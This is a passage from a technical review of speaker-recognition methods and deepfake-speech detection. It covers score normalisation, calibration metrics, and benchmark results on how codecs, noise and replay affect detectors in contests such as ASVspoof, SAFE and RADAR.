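H-norm keeps two sets of these figures for each model, one from impostors on carbon handsets and one from impostors on electret handsets. A classifier guesses which type of handset a new call came from, and the system applies the matching set. Heck and Weintraub also separated the two handset types. Their system compared each customer's model with a background model of many speakers, and they trained one background model for each type. On calls from a different number, choosing the background model that matched the customer's original handset cut the EER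 from 20.0% to 12.7%. Their handset classifier misclassified about 1% of recordings or fewer, but it had only two types to choose from. Gonzalez-Rodriguez notes that a classifier is unlikely to identify channels properly when they come in many combinations.

T-norm needs no list of channels. When a test recording arrives, the system scores it against the models of a set of other speakers and uses the mean and standard deviation of those scores to adjust the claimed speaker's score. Anything unusual about the recording, such as a poor microphone or a short duration, tends to affect all of these scores, so the adjustment removes part of its effect. Gonzalez-Rodriguez credits T-norm with a large improvement in how well systems' thresholds worked. Many systems applied Z-norm and T-norm one after the other for more than a decade.

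### Modelling the channel

By the mid-2000s, researchers were treating the channel as a source of variation that a system could learn, in the same way that it learned differences between speakers. Matějka, Plchot and colleagues (2020), in *13 years of speaker recognition research at BUT*, trace this work at Brno University of Technology. Systems of that period summarised a recording as a supervector, a list of tens of thousands of numbers that describes the typical sounds in it. The model splits the supervector *M* into three parts:

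*M* = *m* + *s* + *c*

Here *m* is the average over all speakers, *s* is what the speaker contributes, and *c* is what the channel contributes.

A toy example with two numbers per recording shows how to find *c*. Speaker A's calls from three phones give (3, 1), (3, 4) and (3, 7), and speaker B's give (5, 2), (5, 5) and (5, 8). Subtracting each speaker's average leaves variation only in the second number, so that is the direction in which phones move a recording. A new recording at (5, 2) is closer to A's call at (3, 1) than to B's call at (5, 8), but when the system ignores the second number, the new recording matches B's call exactly.

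Eigenchannel methods do this with real supervectors. The Brno group found the 50 directions in which recordings of the same speaker varied most and compensated for them. Joint factor analysis also learns the main directions in which speakers differ. It estimates the speaker and channel contributions together, then discards the channel contribution. The Brno system used 300 directions for speakers and 100 for channels.

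Najim Dehak, a speech researcher, found that the discarded channel factors, which were supposed to be speaker-free, still distinguished speakers quite well. This led to the i-vector, which compresses the supervector to between 200 and 600 numbers that hold speaker and channel information together. A separate model, probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), then learns how much i-vectors vary between speakers and how much they vary between recordings of one speaker. It uses both amounts to calculate how much more likely a pair of recordings is if they come from the same speaker than if they come from different speakers. PLDA needs many training recordings of each speaker over different equipment. For synthetic speech, the equivalent would be the same clips sent through many codecs and platforms, as Xue and colleagues did with seven of them.

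### Neural embeddings

In *Robustness to telephone handset distortion in speaker recognition by discriminative feature design*, Heck, Konig and colleagues (2000) trained a neural network to produce features that would still work when a speaker changed phones. The network learned to tell apart 31 speakers, each recorded over several handsets, and had a narrow middle layer of 34 units. After training, they removed the layers used to identify the 31 speakers and used the narrow layer's output as features for ordinary speaker recognition. This reduced errors by as much as 28% on the 1998 NIST data.

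Modern systems use much the same method on a far larger scale. Engineers train an x-vector network to identify speakers. The network processes a recording slice by slice, then takes the mean and standard deviation of the results over time. After training, engineers discard the final layer and use an inner layer's output, typically 512 numbers, as the embedding. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a baseline trained on nearly 14,000 speakers.

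The usual x-vector recipe relies heavily on augmentation, which means training on deliberately degraded copies. It adds about two copies of each recording, corrupted with noise, reverberation, music or babble. Matějka and colleagues report that augmentation greatly improves x-vectors but does little for i-vectors.

Matějka and colleagues also trained each technique on the data available at the time of each evaluation from 2004 to 2018. Newer techniques generally made fewer errors. The exception was 2004, when x-vectors did worse than i-vectors, probably because there was too little data to train the x-vector network. The group then trained every technique only on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube, and tested them on NIST's telephone calls. X-vectors handled this mismatch best, but only they were trained with augmentation, so the network design may not be the only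 reason.

The 2021 evaluation included trials that compared a phone call with the soundtrack of a video. One of the best systems still did better when both recordings came from the same kind of source, but the gap was fairly small at settings that allow many false alarms. According to the 2020 editorial, researchers have solved channel mismatch "to a great extent". But error rates depend heavily on the test. The best published EERs for the 2010 English telephone calls fell below 1%, partly because researchers had tuned their systems to that test, according to Matějka and colleagues. On NIST's 2024 data, the embeddings that *Xi+* (2025) compares had EERs between about 12% and 18%.

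### The cost of a decision

Because the EER takes the best threshold for granted, NIST relied mainly on a measure that used each system's own yes-or-no decisions, the detection cost function:

*C* = *C*miss × *P*target × *P*miss + *C*FA × (1 − *P*target) × *P*FA

*P*miss is the share of targets the system misses, and *P*FA is the share of impostors it accepts, known as false alarms. *C*miss and *C*FA are the weights given to each kind of error, and *P*target is the assumed share of trials that are targets. For years NIST set these last three to 10, 1 and 0.01. It then divided the total by 0.1, which is the total for a system that rejects every trial without listening. The result is *P*miss + 9.9 × *P*FA, and a useful system must score below 1. In 2010 NIST changed the settings so that false alarms counted about 100 times more relative to misses.

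The actual cost uses the threshold a team chose before seeing the answers. The minimum cost uses the best threshold, which nobody can know until NIST releases the answers. The difference between them is the calibration loss. Gonzalez-Rodriguez considers the choice of threshold perhaps the most critical part of a NIST entry.

The same distinction matters for detectors of AI-made speech, with synthetic files as the targets. In an invented example, a detector's scores for real speech follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for synthetic speech follow a curve of the same width with a mean of 4. The operator sets the threshold at 2.33. Then a platform starts compressing everything with a codec that adds 1 to every score.

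| | Clean, threshold 2.33 | After codec, threshold 2.33 | After codec, threshold 3.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real files wrongly flagged | 1.0% | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| Synthetic files missed | 4.7% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| EER | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Share of flags that are right, if 1 file in 100 is synthetic | 49% | 10% | 49% |
| Actual cost (10, 1, 0.01) | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Minimum cost | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

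The EER stays the same because every score shifts equally, but users get many more false alarms. Out of 10,000 files, 100 are synthetic and 9,900 are real. Without the codec, the detector catches 95 of the synthetic files and wrongly flags 99 real ones, so about half its flags are right. With the codec, it catches nearly all 100 synthetic files but also flags about 909 real ones, so only one flag in ten is right. Its actual cost rises to 0.91, barely better than never flagging anything. Moving the threshold to 3.33 restores the original figures, but the operator has to know that the codec was used and how it shifts the scores.

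A codec could also lower scores. If this one lowered them by 1, the detector would flag almost no real speech but would miss about 25% of the synthetic files.

### Likelihood ratios and Cllr

A system can report a likelihood ratio instead of a score. The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the file is synthetic than if it is real. In speaker recognition, the two possibilities are "same speaker" and "different speakers". For the invented detector, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 4*s* − 8 for a score of *s*. A score of 2 gives a ratio of 1, meaning the evidence is equally probable either way. A score of 3 gives e⁴, or about 55.

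The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence separately from how common fakes are. If a fact-checker thinks a clip is as likely to be synthetic as real, the starting odds are 1 to 1, and a ratio of 55 raises them to 55 to 1, a 98% probability that the clip is synthetic. On a platform where 1 file in 100 is synthetic, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and the same ratio gives a probability of only 36%.

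*The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) gives an exact test of whether a system's likelihood ratios are well calibrated. A reported ratio of 55 should occur 55 times as often among targets as among non-targets. The codec breaks this rule by raising a score of 2 to 3. The true ratio is then 1, but the detector still reports 55.

They also derive a simple way to calibrate a system whose scores form two bell curves of equal width. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is *a* × *s* + *b*, where *s* is the score, *a* is the distance between the two means divided by the variance, and *b* is −*a* times the midpoint between the means. With means of 0 and 4 and a variance of 1, *a* is 4 and *b* is −8, which gives the formula above. They fitted these lines on the 2008 NIST data and applied them to the 2010 data, using recordings of five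 different lengths. The results were almost as good as the best possible calibration for those scores. This depended on the score distributions being close to bell curves, and they do not recommend the method for other distributions.

To measure the quality of likelihood ratios across all thresholds, researchers use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. For detectors of synthetic files it is:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over synthetic files + average of log₂(1 + LR) over real files]

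A system that gives every file a ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1, and a perfect system has a Cllr of 0. Confident mistakes raise Cllr the most. A real file with a ratio of 55 adds a penalty of 5.8, compared with about 0.03 for one with a ratio of 1/55. If Cllr is above 1, users would do better to ignore the system's ratios. For the invented detector, the codec raises Cllr from about 0.09 to about 0.3 but leaves the EER at 2.3%.

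NIST offered Cllr, a metric for scoring likelihood ratios, as an option in 2006 and made likelihood ratios compulsory in 2012. By 2021 it was setting the decision thresholds itself. These thresholds depend only on the weight given to each type of error and the assumed share of same-speaker trials, so teams only had to produce accurate likelihood ratios. Most of the best systems were well calibrated for speech, even though the trials mixed languages and compared phone calls with videos.

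### From speaker recognition to ASVspoof

Speech synthesis created a new problem for speaker recognition because a good clone of a customer's voice should score highly against that customer's model. The system therefore needs a separate program to check whether the voice is genuine. Speaker recognition researchers began the ASVspoof contests for this purpose in 2015, naming them after the spoofing of automatic speaker verification. Some researchers still work on both speaker recognition and fake audio detection. Johan Rohdin and Anna Silnova, for example, worked on the Brno history of speaker recognition and on WeDefense, an open-source toolkit for detecting fake audio.

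Researchers moved from speaker recognition into fake-audio detection faster than the practice of calibration did. Contests in fake-audio detection long favoured the EER, and Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues (2026) note in *WeDefense* that calibration has had little attention in this field. In 2024, ASVspoof 5 adopted the minimum detection cost as its main measure and encouraged entrants to report the actual cost and Cllr as well.

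Zhang and colleagues tested how much calibration matters on the ASVspoof 5 data, which includes more than 2,000 speakers and 32 attack methods. They trained ResNet18, a conventional image-style network applied to spectrograms, and a detector built on the pretrained speech encoder wav2vec 2.0. They then used logistic regression to fit a scale and an offset, like the 4 and −8 above, to each detector's scores. The fit used the development set, which teams could examine while building their systems, whereas the evaluation set was new.

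| Detector | Calibration | Cllr, development set | Cllr, evaluation set | Actual cost, evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 4.14 | 5.92 | 0.89 |
| ResNet18 | Logistic regression | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Pretrained encoder | None | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.42 |
| Pretrained encoder | Logistic regression | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

The detector built on the pretrained encoder had an EER of 8.1% on the evaluation set, far better than ResNet18's 32.6%. Without calibration, its Cllr was 1.28, so its likelihood ratios were worse than giving every file a ratio of 1. Calibration cut its actual cost almost in half without changing the order of the scores or the EER. For ResNet18, calibration removed a large penalty but left a Cllr of 0.91, because scaling and shifting the scores cannot separate real and synthetic files whose scores overlap.

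Calibration also transferred imperfectly. The better detector's Cllr was 0.08 on the data used to fit it and 0.56 on new data. By van Leeuwen and Brümmer's formulas, a perfectly calibrated system with bell-shaped scores and an EER of 8.1% would have a Cllr of about 0.29. Differences between the evaluation and development files probably explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues list overfitting and such mismatches as the usual causes. The mismatch here may include unfamiliar generators as well as codecs.

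### Where the comparison with detectors breaks down

Speaker recognition testing showed that a system can learn to tolerate different equipment, and that its threshold needs as much testing as its EER. Some of the field's methods apply directly to detecting AI-made content. The equivalent of H-norm, for example, would be to compare a suspect clip's score with the scores of real recordings that went through the same codec. This works only if the analyst can identify the codec, just as H-norm requires identifying the handset.

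Speaker recognition is also easier than detecting AI-made speech in one respect. Telephone lines preserve much of what distinguishes one voice from another, as the low EERs on the 2010 calls show. Many generator artifacts lie in frequencies that phone lines remove, and calibration cannot restore them.

Generators also change much faster than voices. A model of a person's voice stays useful for a long time, and a new speaker still resembles the thousands in the training data, but a new generator may leave none of the traces that a detector has learned. Zhang and colleagues trained one detector on PartialSpoof, a collection of recordings with short fake passages inserted. Its EER was 0.8% on PartialSpoof's evaluation set and 34.5% on ASVspoof 5's, though the two sets differ in more than their generators. Gonzalez-Rodriguez identified a similar weakness in speaker recognition in 2014. Systems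 worked very well with plenty of development data from similar conditions, but adapting them to new conditions was the biggest challenge.

The other difference is that the people in NIST's impostor trials were ordinary speakers who were not trying to fool anyone. A forger can test a detector and choose whatever defeats it. ASVspoof 5 includes attacks aimed at particular detectors, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of one older design to these attacks. Its EER rose from 21.8% on the development set to 50.4% on the evaluation set.

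A forger can also choose the channel. Suppose a forger applies a codec that lowers the invented detector's scores by 1, but only to fakes. Real speech still averages 0, while synthetic speech now averages 3. At the old threshold the detector misses 25% of the fakes, the same as if the codec had affected all speech. But the two score distributions are now closer together, so the EER rises from 2.3% to 6.7%. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the fakes but also flag more real speech.

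## How much do compression and resampling hurt speech detectors?

Real codecs are less regular than the one in the invented example, which moved every score by 1. Speech researchers have measured the effects of real codecs mainly through contests, in which organisers process a large collection of files and many teams run their detectors on the processed files.

### Telephone calls in ASVspoof 2021

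ASVspoof 2021 was the first contest in its series to put speech through codecs and telephone networks. Liu and colleagues built its telephone task from the speakers and generators of the 2019 contest and added many new sentences. The 13 generators were a mix of text-to-speech systems and voice converters, which make a recording of one person sound like another.

The organisers sent both the real and the synthetic files through seven conditions. One left the files unchanged, and five sent them through an internet telephone exchange, each with a different codec (A-law, µ-law, GSM, G.722 or Opus). In the seventh, the organisers placed calls from a mobile phone in Spain over the public telephone network, where they could neither control nor identify the codecs. Every condition had the same mix of speakers and generators, so a difference in error between two conditions comes from the channel.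 Teams could train only on clean speech from 2019, but they could degrade it themselves with compression software.

*ASVspoof 2021: accelerating progress in spoofed and deepfake speech detection* (Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses tandem detection cost as its main measure. The detector screens callers before a speaker recognition system, and the measure adds up the harm from rejecting real callers and accepting fakes, at the best possible threshold. The cost is 1 if the detector lets everything through. It stays above 0 even with a perfect detector, because the speaker recognition system also makes errors on real voices.

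The best teams coped well, with the winner reaching an EER of 1.32% across all seven conditions. The best of the organisers' four baseline detectors had an EER of 9.26%, but none of the baselines had trained on degraded copies. The ten best systems performed better in the three wideband conditions (no codec, G.722 and Opus, all sampled at 16 kHz) than in the four narrowband ones, which sample at 8 kHz and so carry nothing above 4 kHz. GSM and the public telephone network were the worst of the narrowband conditions. Distance hardly mattered, as calls from France to Singapore gave about the same results as calls within one local network.

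These averages hide large differences between generators. The voice converter A18 was hard to detect even without a codec, with a median detection cost of about 0.4 among the ten best systems. GSM raised that to about 0.7 and the public telephone network to more than 0.8, close to the value for having no detector. A bank that relied on the winner's 1.32% error rate would be poorly protected against a caller using this converter over an ordinary phone line.

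### Media files and unfamiliar recordings

A separate task in the same contest imitated audio posted online. The organisers compressed real and synthetic speech as MP3, M4A or Ogg, each at a lower and a higher bitrate. In two further conditions, they compressed it twice with different codecs. For six weeks, teams could test their detectors on a small "progress" set up to three times a day. They then had four days to make one submission on the full evaluation set.

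On the progress set, 23 of 33 systems had an EER below 10%, and the best was below 1%. On the evaluation set, every system was above 15%. Two differences between the sets could explain the higher error rates. The evaluation set included compression settings that the progress set lacked, and it drew on two collections of speech, from voice conversion contests held in 2018 and 2020, that no ASVspoof contest had used before. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues recalculated the EER with real recordings from one collection at a time. The table gives their results for the winner and the best baseline, with all compression settings pooled.

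| Source of the real recordings | Winner's EER | Baseline's EER |
|---|---|---|
| All three collections | 15.6% | 22.4% |
| 2018 voice conversion contest | 23.4% | 34.4% |
| 2020 voice conversion contest | 17.0% | 31.5% |
| ASVspoof 2019, the collection used for training | 0.6% | 3.6% |

Every row uses the same synthetic files and codecs. When the real recordings came from the collection that teams had trained on, compression barely affected the winner's performance. When they came from elsewhere, the detectors gave them much lower scores for genuineness, even without compression, because the detectors had been trained to recognize real speech from one collection of English sentences.

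Compression had a small, irregular effect. A higher bitrate helped with MP3 but made no clear difference with M4A or Ogg. Speech compressed with two codecs was easier to judge than speech compressed with MP3 or M4A alone, so the number of compression steps did not reliably predict how much harder the speech became to judge.

Later systems did much better by starting from a pretrained encoder, which the contest rules did not allow. Liu and colleagues list one with an EER of 2.85% on the same media files and 0.82% on the telephone files. That system also used degraded copies of the training audio, so the encoder may not account for all the improvement.

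### The hidden test without silences

Detectors may also have relied on silences. Real recordings in the 2019 collection often have long silences at the start or end. Voice converters reproduce them because they work from a recording, while text-to-speech systems usually leave them out. To check whether detectors were using this difference, the organisers added a set of files to each task, without telling the teams, and used software to cut every stretch without speech from those files.

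The ten best systems did substantially worse on the shortened files in both the telephone and the media task, and text-to-speech accounted for most of the loss. Liu and colleagues then tried a crude detector that measures only the share of a file that contains no speech. On uncompressed files from the 2019 collection, it separated real from synthetic speech with an EER of 25%. When the real recordings came from the 2020 collection, it did no better than guessing, with an EER of 51%. It also separated real speech in the 2019 collection from real speech in the 2018 collection, with an EER of 12%, so any detector that had learned this cue would have been recognising the database a file came from.

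Silences are easy to trim, and podcast editors do it routinely, so a detector that relies on their length will fail after an ordinary edit. Pauses may also contain room noise that a generator would not produce, which Liu and colleagues regard as legitimate evidence. Cutting the pauses removed both cues, so the drop in performance on the hidden files somewhat overstates how much the detectors depended on the length of silences.

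### Blind tests in the SAFE challenge

ASVspoof teams had the test files and returned scores. In the 2025 SAFE challenge, teams instead uploaded their programs, which Trapeznikov and colleagues ran on machines cut off from the internet, so the teams never saw the files. Each program had to label every file "real" or "generated". A public leaderboard showed results on part of the data, with source names hidden. Twelve teams made more than 700 submissions in the first round.

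Feedback from the leaderboard helped teams a great deal. The winner, a team from the Politecnico di Milano, scored a balanced accuracy of 0.52 with its first submission and 0.87 with its last. No team scored above 0.65 on its first submission. A newsroom that installs a detector gets no such feedback, so its accuracy may be closer to the winner's first score than to its last.

Each of the three tasks used the same 4,200 real recordings, 200 from each of 21 sources that ranged from podcasts to shortwave radio. The synthetic files came from 13 text-to-speech systems:

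- Task 1 had 2,600 unprocessed clips.
- Task 2 had 4,940 clips, made by taking 20 clips from each system and adding 18 processed versions of every one.
- Task 3 had 2,600 clips, which the organisers had laundered with car noise, added reverberation, playback through the air, or all of these together.

The winning team's detectors caught 79% of the synthetic clips in Task 1, 67% in Task 2 and 39% in Task 3. They cleared 95% of the real recordings in Task 1 and 92% in Task 3. Since those recordings never changed, the small decline must come from the team submitting a slightly different detector for each task. Other teams' detectors changed far more between tasks. Purdue University's caught 44% of the synthetic clips in Task 2 and 60% in Task 3, but the share of real recordings it cleared fell from 90% to 50%.

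Trapeznikov and colleagues report balanced accuracy for each type of processing. The share of fakes that the winning detector caught can be calculated from those figures and the share of real recordings it correctly labeled as real.

| Processing of the synthetic clips | Balanced accuracy | Fakes caught (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 79% |
| Vorbis, 16 kbps | 0.86 | 79% |
| MP3, 16 kbps | 0.83 | 73% |
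| Resampling up to 48 kHz | 0.82 | 71% |
| Resampling down to 16 kHz | 0.77 | 61% |
| AAC, 16 kbps | 0.77 | 61% |
| MP3, then AAC | 0.73 | 53% |
| Simulated phone line | 0.71 | 49% |
| Added noise | 0.70 | 47% |
| Opus, 16 kbps | 0.69 | 45% |
| MP3, then AAC, then MP3 | 0.67 | 41% |
| Laundering: reverberation | 0.75 | 58% |
| Laundering: car noise | 0.67 | 42% |
| Laundering: playback through the air | 0.62 | 32% |
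| Laundering: all three | 0.58 | 24% |

Each row for ordinary processing covers only 260 clips, so differences of a few points mean little. At the same bitrate, the effects of four codecs ranged from no visible loss with Vorbis to a loss of about 34 points with Opus. Chaining codecs did more harm than using one, unlike in ASVspoof 2021, where the bitrates were mostly much higher. Resampling up to 48 kHz removes no information from the audio, so if the drop from 79% to 71% is more than chance, it comes from how the detector handles the resampled audio.

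Noise was the most consistent problem. It lowered the balanced accuracy of all five leading teams, and the Purdue detector caught almost none of the noisy fakes. Opus compression had a less consistent effect. A team from Beijing caught about 95% of the Opus fakes, a higher share than it caught of the unprocessed fakes, which fits the earlier suspicion that its detector treated compression itself as a sign of fakery.

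Two choices by the organisers make the figures look worse than everyday processing would. They used a bitrate of 16 kbps, which is harsh for MP3 or AAC. For Task 3, they chose the operations that most reduced the catch rate of detectors they already had. That is a sensible way to imitate a forger who can run such tests, but it means the 39% figure reflects selected attacks, and accidental background noise may have a smaller effect.

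The SAFE organisers processed only the fakes, so their results don't show how often a detector would label a real voice as fake after Opus compression at 16 kbps. The test included a set of real phone calls sampled at 8 kHz, but these are only indirect evidence, because they don't show how a detector would label a good recording after compression. The winner correctly identified about 99% of the calls as real, so narrow bandwidth alone did not cause it to label them as fake. The Purdue detector correctly identified only about 64%.

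Unfamiliar real speech caused the worst false alarms, which had little to do with sound quality. The winner wrongly flagged more than half of the recordings from a collection of Arabic speech sampled at 48 kHz, and the Purdue detector flagged nearly all of them. Unfamiliar real speech had also caused errors in 2021 that codecs could not explain.

### Chains of processing in the RADAR challenge

The RADAR Challenge 2026 processed both classes. Luong and colleagues passed each file through a fixed sequence of steps and applied each step with a set probability, so that one clip might go through almost unchanged and the next might lose its pauses, gain music and end up as a low-bitrate MP3. The main steps in the final phase were these:

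| Step | Chance of applying it |
|---|---|
| Trimming silence at the start and end | 75% |
| Adding reverberation | 20% |
| Adding background music | 20% |
| Adding sound effects | 20% |
| Keeping only the telephone band, 300 to 3400 Hz | 10% |
| Resampling to 8 kHz | 10% |
| Compressing with Opus, MP3 or AAC | 50% |
| Simulating gaps in a stream | 10% |

If the organisers drew each step independently, about 19% of the files lost everything above 4 kHz. Three quarters lost at least half of their opening and closing silence, which removed most of the cue that the hidden test revealed in 2021.

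The final phase had 102,726 utterances, 50,000 of them real, in English, Singapore English, Mandarin, Taiwanese Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. Ten text-to-speech systems produced the synthetic ones. An earlier phase used only English and milder processing. The organisers' baseline paired a pretrained encoder with AASIST and was trained on the 2019 ASVspoof data. The teams did much better than this baseline, whose EER was 37.7% in the first phase and 42.6% in the second, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

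| Entry | First phase, English | Final phase, six language groups |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 1.27% (1st) | 5.67% (2nd) |
| Team B | 4.46% (2nd) | 9.05% (4th) |
| Team C | 4.63% (3rd) | 5.10% (1st) |
| Team J | 16.03% (10th) | 8.04% (3rd) |
| Baseline | 37.71% | 42.6% |

Between the first and final phases, Team A's EER more than quadrupled and Team J's halved. First-phase scores were therefore a weak guide to final scores, even among teams that had all beaten the baseline. Teams had more chances to adjust their detectors in the first phase, when they could submit twice a day for 11 days, than in the final phase, when they could submit once a day for eight days. They also knew which language to expect in the first phase.

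The gap between 42.6% and 5.10% shows that the processed files still contained plenty of evidence. We don't know how much the processing reduced accuracy, because Luong and colleagues did not publish results for unprocessed copies of the same files, or separate results for each language or processing step. New generators and languages may account for much of the baseline's failure. The researchers also acknowledge that commercial platforms may process sound in ways their simulation does not reproduce.

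### One detector on clean and coded speech

Because the telephone task of 2021 reused the speakers and generators of 2019, researchers can compare a detector's results on the two sets. In *Spooftral*, Weizman, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot (2026) adapted Voxtral, a model that processes sound and text together, to label speech as real or fake. They trained it on the 2019 data, with noise, MP3 and Opus compression added to some copies. Its EER was 0.41% on the clean 2019 test and 6.46% on the telephone test. An earlier system had reached 0.82% on the same telephone files, so the calls had preserved evidence that this detector missed. Weizman and colleagues suggest that Voxtral's sound encoder may ignore small traces of synthesis because it comes from a speech recogniser, designed to produce the same transcript whatever the phone line.

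*Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression* instead looks for measurements that codecs barely change. The researchers summarised each recording with 36 numbers describing resonances, the shape of the spectrum, pitch and loudness. Only four separated real from synthetic speech by a wide margin, and all four describe the first formant. The researchers trained one classifier on those four and another on all 36, both on clean speech, and compared them with a version of AASIST they had trained from scratch.

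| Test files | Four formant features | All 36 features | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 development set, familiar generators | 17.0% | 9.5% | – |
| 2019 evaluation set, new generators | 19.8% | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| 2021, no codec | 21.6% | 18.0% | 23.7% |
| 2021, Opus | 21.8% | 20.8% | 36.8% |
| 2021, µ-law | 25.0% | 28.1% | 24.5% |
| 2021, GSM | 22.3% | 24.1% | 35.8% |
| 2021, public telephone network | 21.6% | 31.1% | 46.7% |
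| 2021, all seven conditions | 22.9% | 23.5% | 30.7% |

The four features barely change from one codec to another. But across all seven conditions they perform almost the same as the set of 36, and each classifier is wrong more than one time in five. The larger set does better on wideband speech and worse on narrowband speech, and these differences nearly cancel out. Stable features help when the recording's channel is unknown, because one threshold works for every channel, but stability doesn't make the detector accurate.

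The paper's summary attributes the larger classifier's 14-point rise in error, from 9.5% to 23.5%, to codecs. Judging by the table, codecs seem to account for only about 5.5 of those points, compared with a 1.3-point rise for the four formant features. New generators added 6.7 points before any telephone transmission, and the new uncompressed recordings added another 1.8.

The AASIST column needs even more caution. The paper attributes the jump from 1.7% to 23.7% to unseen generators, but both sets contain the same 13, so something else went wrong, perhaps in how this version of AASIST handled the new recordings. Its 30.7% overall was also far worse than the 9.26% of the contest's own baseline, which was likewise trained on clean speech. The rise from 23.7% without a codec to 46.7% on the public phone network still shows that phone lines hurt this detector, but it is weak evidence about others.

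### Codec by codec on ASVspoof 5

The next contest, ASVspoof 5, merged the telephone and media tasks. According to *ASVspoof 5* (2024), the organisers crowdsourced both the source speech and the attacks, so the recordings vary more than studio speech does. The evaluation set has 138,688 real and 542,086 synthetic recordings, with 16 attacks that do not appear in the training data.

*Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues, 2026) gives separate error rates for seven codec conditions. Six lie between 2.88% and 3.49%, and the worst is 4.48%. The rates vary much more across attacks, from 0.48% to 7.74%, so for this detector the choice of generator mattered far more than the choice of codec. However, the detector was trained on copies made with the same seven codecs, so the narrow range shows how well it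 handles codecs it was trained on. The paper gives no error rate for uncompressed speech, so readers can't work out how much the codecs raised the error rate.

The detector company Neural Defend tested its own system on all 12 conditions of the same set. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports an EER of 0.14%, with 521 errors in 680,774 recordings. In the 2024 contest, the best entry had an EER of 2.59% and the AASIST baseline had 29.12%.

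Farhadipour and colleagues identify conditions only by code number. In the table, we assume that the numbers follow the order in which Selvarajan and colleagues list the conditions. If so, the worst condition in Farhadipour and colleagues' study is speech sent through real devices over Bluetooth or cable, although they describe it as the most compressed.

| Condition | EER, Farhadipour and colleagues | EER, Selvarajan and colleagues |
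|---|---|---|
| No compression | – | 0.05% |
| Opus, wideband | 3.13% | 0.14% |
| AMR, wideband | 2.88% | 0.17% |
| Speex, wideband | 3.19% | 0.04% |
| Opus, narrowband | 3.49% | 0.29% |
| AMR, narrowband | 3.32% | 0.13% |
| Speex, narrowband | 3.05% | 0.10% |
| Real devices | 4.48% | 0.10% |
| MP3 | – | 0.03% |
| M4A | – | 0.11% |
| EnCodec, a neural codec | – | 0.28% |
| MP3, then EnCodec | – | 0.35% |

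In 2021, narrowband speech was clearly harder than wideband speech. Here the difference is slight, and for some codecs wideband is harder. Opus is the exception, as both detectors make more errors on its narrowband version. The company's highest error rate, for MP3 followed by EnCodec, is seven times its rate on uncompressed files but is still only about one mistake in 300.

All three detectors with results for individual attacks did worst on A28, a publicly available version of the text-to-speech system YourTTS. The 7.74% in the Farhadipour study is for A28, as is the lowest catch rate reported by Weizman and colleagues, and A28 produced 146 of the 302 fakes that Neural Defend's system missed.

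### Speech from video sites and social platforms

Neural Defend's system did much worse on YouTube audio than on podcasts, audiobooks or read speech in another of its tests, ShiftySpeech. That dataset rebuilds real recordings with a range of vocoders, keeping the method of faking largely constant while varying the source of the speech. Selvarajan and colleagues found EERs of 0.02% to 0.59% for podcasts, audiobooks and read speech in Chinese or Japanese, but 5.42% for YouTube audio. Of the 690 real recordings that the system wrongly flagged in the whole test, 646 came from YouTube. Selvarajan and colleagues point to compression and noise in YouTube audio, though its topics, speakers and microphones also differ from those of audiobooks.

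Neural Defend's test on ML-ITW, a collection of real and fake speech in 14 languages from seven social platforms, is closest to a fact-checker's work. Its system had an equal error rate (EER) of 11.05% there, against 0.14% on ASVspoof 5. The collection's makers had tested eleven academic detectors, which had EERs between 40% and 50%. At its normal threshold, Neural Defend's system caught 78.8% of the fakes and correctly passed 95.7% of the real clips. It caught 92.8% of the fakes on TikTok and 66.3% on RedNote. It wrongly flagged 12.8% of real clips on Bilibili and 0.5% on TikTok.

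Nobody has uncompressed copies of these clips, and the platforms differ in language, in the generators people use and in how much music accompanies the speech. It is therefore impossible to tell from the figures how much of the gap between TikTok and RedNote comes from compression. Adjusting the threshold would not close much of the overall gap. The system scores files from 0 to 1 and flags those above 0.5, but 72% of the fakes it missed scored below 0.1. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch only about 28% of them and would also flag more real speech.

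## What happens when synthetic speech is played aloud and re-recorded?

Replay means playing a clip aloud and recording it again, so unlike compression, it takes the audio out of digital form and back. The visual equivalent is photographing a picture on a screen. In the SAFE contest, replay hurt detection more than any other single operation, and the winner caught only about 32% of the replayed synthetic clips.

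### What the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone do

A loudspeaker plays some frequencies more strongly than others and loses the lowest and highest ones. Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019), in *ASVspoof 2019*, measured phones, tablets, laptops, headphones and studio speakers in 40 combinations of device and volume. The band holding nearly all of the sound's power was about 7.5 kHz wide on the poorest device and 17 kHz wide on the best. Its lower edge ranged from 200 Hz to 1.5 kHz.

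Loudspeakers also add frequencies. If a loudspeaker turns an input *x* into *x* + 0.1*x*², tones at 500 and 700 Hz also produce fainter tones at 1000 and 1400 Hz (harmonics) and at 200 and 1200 Hz, the difference and sum of the originals (intermodulation). Playing a clip louder usually makes this distortion worse. Malik, Malik and Baumann (2019), in *Towards Vulnerability Analysis of Voice-Driven Interfaces and Countermeasures for Replay Attacks*, used such linked frequencies as a sign of playback. They had only 12 original recordings, so their test illustrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how reliable the cue is.

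The room adds echoes, which its impulse response describes. The list 1, 0.5, 0.25 used earlier was a toy version. A real response sampled at 16 kHz can run to thousands of values. It starts with the direct sound, continues with a few separate reflections from nearby surfaces and ends in a dense, fading tail. Two numbers summarise it:

- The reverberation time, or T60, is how long the tail takes to fall by 60 decibels, to a millionth of its energy.
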